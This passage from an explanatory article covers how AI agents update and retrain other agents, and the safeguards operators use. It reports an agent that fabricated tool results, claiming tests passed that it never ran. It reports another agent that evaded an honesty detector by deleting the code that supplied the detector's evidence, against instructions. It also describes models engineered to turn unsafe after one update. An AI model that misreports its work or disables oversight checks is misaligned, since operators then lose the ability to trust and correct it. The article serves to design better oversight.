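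The archive is partly a form of rollback, since it let the system return to any earlier agent. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the latest working version, one bad change made later improvements harder, much as failed repairs did in the STRATUS experiments. The archive also let the system keep agents that were temporarily worse, and the ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent included two whose scores had dropped. An operator can tolerate weak versions in an archive because they don't serve customers there.

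The experiment avoided most of the difficulties of live updating. Each version started afresh in a sandbox (an isolated environment), which is more like replacing a system than patching it, so no new version inherited an unfinished task.

### How an agent defeated a check on its honesty

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to reduce a kind of false report. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to read a very long conversation, it sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without calling the tool. In one case, it reported that six tests had passed when it hadn't run any.

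To detect imitated tool calls, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the record whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a call. Each agent attempted three tasks and received up to 2 points per task, based on whether it had avoided imitating calls and had used tools throughout.

Over 150 rounds, one agent reached an average score of 1.67 out of 2.0 with methods that included deleting invented tool results from its output. Another scored 2.0 after two modifications by removing the code that added the markers the detector looked for, despite instructions not to change the markers. Its false reports continued undetected. The researchers had also hidden the detection code from the agent, and they found that this kind of cheating was more common when they didn't hide the code.

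The agent couldn't edit the detector, but it could edit the code that supplied the detector's evidence. An operator should therefore prevent the agent from editing the code that records tool calls, as well as the test files.

### Systems with fewer fixed parts

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the rules for choosing agents and keeping the archive, and the agents couldn't change them. Some newer designs remove such limits. Hyperagents, a 2026 system, can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. This may help it improve faster, but it leaves the operator less fixed code in which to place a check.

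Other systems modify themselves while they work. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Gödel Agent, which uses monkey patching to replace functions in its own running program. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools during use. These are live updates, so a new function may have to work with data the old one left behind.

The survey also covers the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. An agent can do well on current tests and still produce poor descendants. An operator who tests only the current version could therefore approve a change that makes later changes worse.

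Agents can also retrain other models. In 2026, Anthropic had AI agents work as researchers and train models to avoid ten failures, such as deceiving or flattering users. The best method outperformed ideas from experienced human researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. But Anthropic warned that the training might have damaged abilities the company hadn't measured. The company also hadn't tested whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

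### Why behavioural tests are weaker evidence for agents

Tests of ordinary code miss many faults, but an engineer can read the code to judge how it will behave in cases the tests don't cover. Nobody can yet do this reliably with a model's weights. An agent may also act differently given the same input twice, so tests can miss a rare harmful action, just as a short canary release can miss a rare fault. Ge and colleagues note that a change to a prompt, a model or an interface can alter behaviour that developers had already accepted, so a small edit may require repeating all the tests.

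After training on a mixture of good and bad examples, a model may answer ordinary test questions well but misbehave when its input resembles the bad examples. Checking the examples beforehand isn't a complete remedy, because *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass screening and still make a model misaligned.

There is a further problem if the model will keep learning. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, proved that no test of a model's outputs can guarantee that it will stay safe after its next update, even with an unlimited number of questions. A tiny model with two weights shows the idea:

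```
output = w2 × w1 × input

model A:  w1 = 1,   w2 = 1
model B:  w1 = 10,  w2 = 0.1
```

Both models return their input unchanged, so we can't distinguish them by their outputs. If we train each for one step towards an output of 2 when the input is 1, with a step size of 0.1, each weight moves in proportion to the other weight in the same model. Model A's weights both become 1.1, and its output rises to 1.21. Model B's weights become 10.01 and 1.1, and its output jumps to about 11.

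The real proof does the same with large grids of numbers. It shows that someone can arrange a model's weights so that its current answers stay the same, but one training step on harmless data makes it give a chosen forbidden answer. Larger models can hide more such answers. Bakman and colleagues also trained language models that passed tests of safety, privacy and honesty, then failed them after a single harmless update.

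Those models were built to fail, so the results don't show how often ordinary training produces such a model. But an operator can't assume that approval of one version covers later ones. A model that changes as often as Cursor's Composer would need safety tests several times a day. The operator should also keep the previous weights and use permissions to limit what the agent can do, since a program can check permissions no matter how the model behaves.

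### Whether operator, users or the target must agree

The operator of the agent being changed normally has the best claim to decide whether to allow the change, because that operator gave the agent its job and has to answer for what it does. If the maintenance agent making the change belongs to another company, both agents' operators have to approve it.

Agents can bypass the formal approval process without editing a prompt file. If the operations agent treats every message as an instruction, any agent that can write to it can change its behaviour. The operator should decide which senders may give it instructions and have it treat all other messages as information.

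Users rarely need to approve a corrected tool or a clearer prompt, and the laws described earlier give them little say over individual updates. They have a stronger claim to be consulted when a change affects something they entrusted to the agent. Suppose customers described their finances to a support agent that promised to keep the details private, and a new prompt would let it share those details with the sales team. The operator should ask those customers before making the change, since restoring the old prompt wouldn't make the information private again.

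The two largest developers' published rules leave authority with people. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, prohibits Claude from influencing any model's training, including its own, in ways that the people legitimately responsible haven't authorised. If Claude helps to develop other models, it should follow its instructions and not steer those models towards its own views or try to preserve its own traits. OpenAI's Model Spec prohibits its models from adopting goals of preserving themselves, avoiding shutdown or gathering resources. An agent that edited its own prompt to make itself harder to replace would break both sets of rules.

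These rules shape how the companies train their models, but an operator still has to enforce them, since the agent that removed the markers did so despite an instruction not to.

Requiring the target agent to agree to the change is more controversial. If some AI systems have interests that matter morally, changing their values or erasing their memories could wrong them, and asking first would be a way to show respect. But an agent with harmful aims might refuse the change that would correct those aims. Even if the target agrees, that may not be meaningful consent, because another agent could have edited its prompt to get that answer.

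A reasonable compromise is to let the target agent object to a change but not veto it. The operations agent may report that it has changed only half of the quotas, which is a good reason to delay the change by an hour. A person should read the objection and decide whether to proceed.

### Naming one agent responsible for the whole

If one agent writes the new prompt, another tests it and a third installs it, each may do its part properly while none checks the result. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied this problem with teams of Claude models. A manager agent and eight coding agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which was fatal in the exercise if missed. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both.

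Teams usually caught fewer cases than one agent working alone. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model, and about one point with Sonnet 4.6. But Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on a second task, recommending news articles, so a more capable model doesn't reliably make a safer team.

The researchers then tried different ways of organising the team. Averaged across five models, the changes from the ordinary team were:

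| Arrangement | Change in share of sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| One agent working alone | +24 points |
| Team with a group chat | +13 points, possibly by chance |
| Team with a written safety document | +15 points |
| Team with a named safety lead | +26 points |
| Team with both the document and the lead | +32 points |

The safety lead was one of the eight coding agents, responsible for the safety of the finished program and authorized to change any file. Making every agent responsible didn't reliably close the gap, nor did having them all refer concerns to the manager or review each other's work.

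Agents with a lead were more likely to test the complete program, notice harm and try to fix it. Once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for these three behaviours, the lead's advantage fell from 26 points to six. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap on the news task, where the lead alone also helped less consistently.

The study measured which side of a forced trade-off the teams favoured and took the single agent's choice as the standard, so a higher score doesn't mean that a team wrote better software. For example, a program that treated every patient would catch every case, but each treatment would cost $4,000. The study also used only Claude models, and none of the teams updated a running agent.

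The finding still suggests that, for such updates, one named agent should test the complete modified agent, including on a copy of an unfinished task, and have the authority to stop the change. The lead in the experiment could also rewrite anything. That would be risky here because a mistaken or compromised lead could alter both the target and the tests. Limiting the lead to stopping an update or restoring the old version would be safer, although nobody has shown that this works equally well. A person would still have to be accountable for the update.
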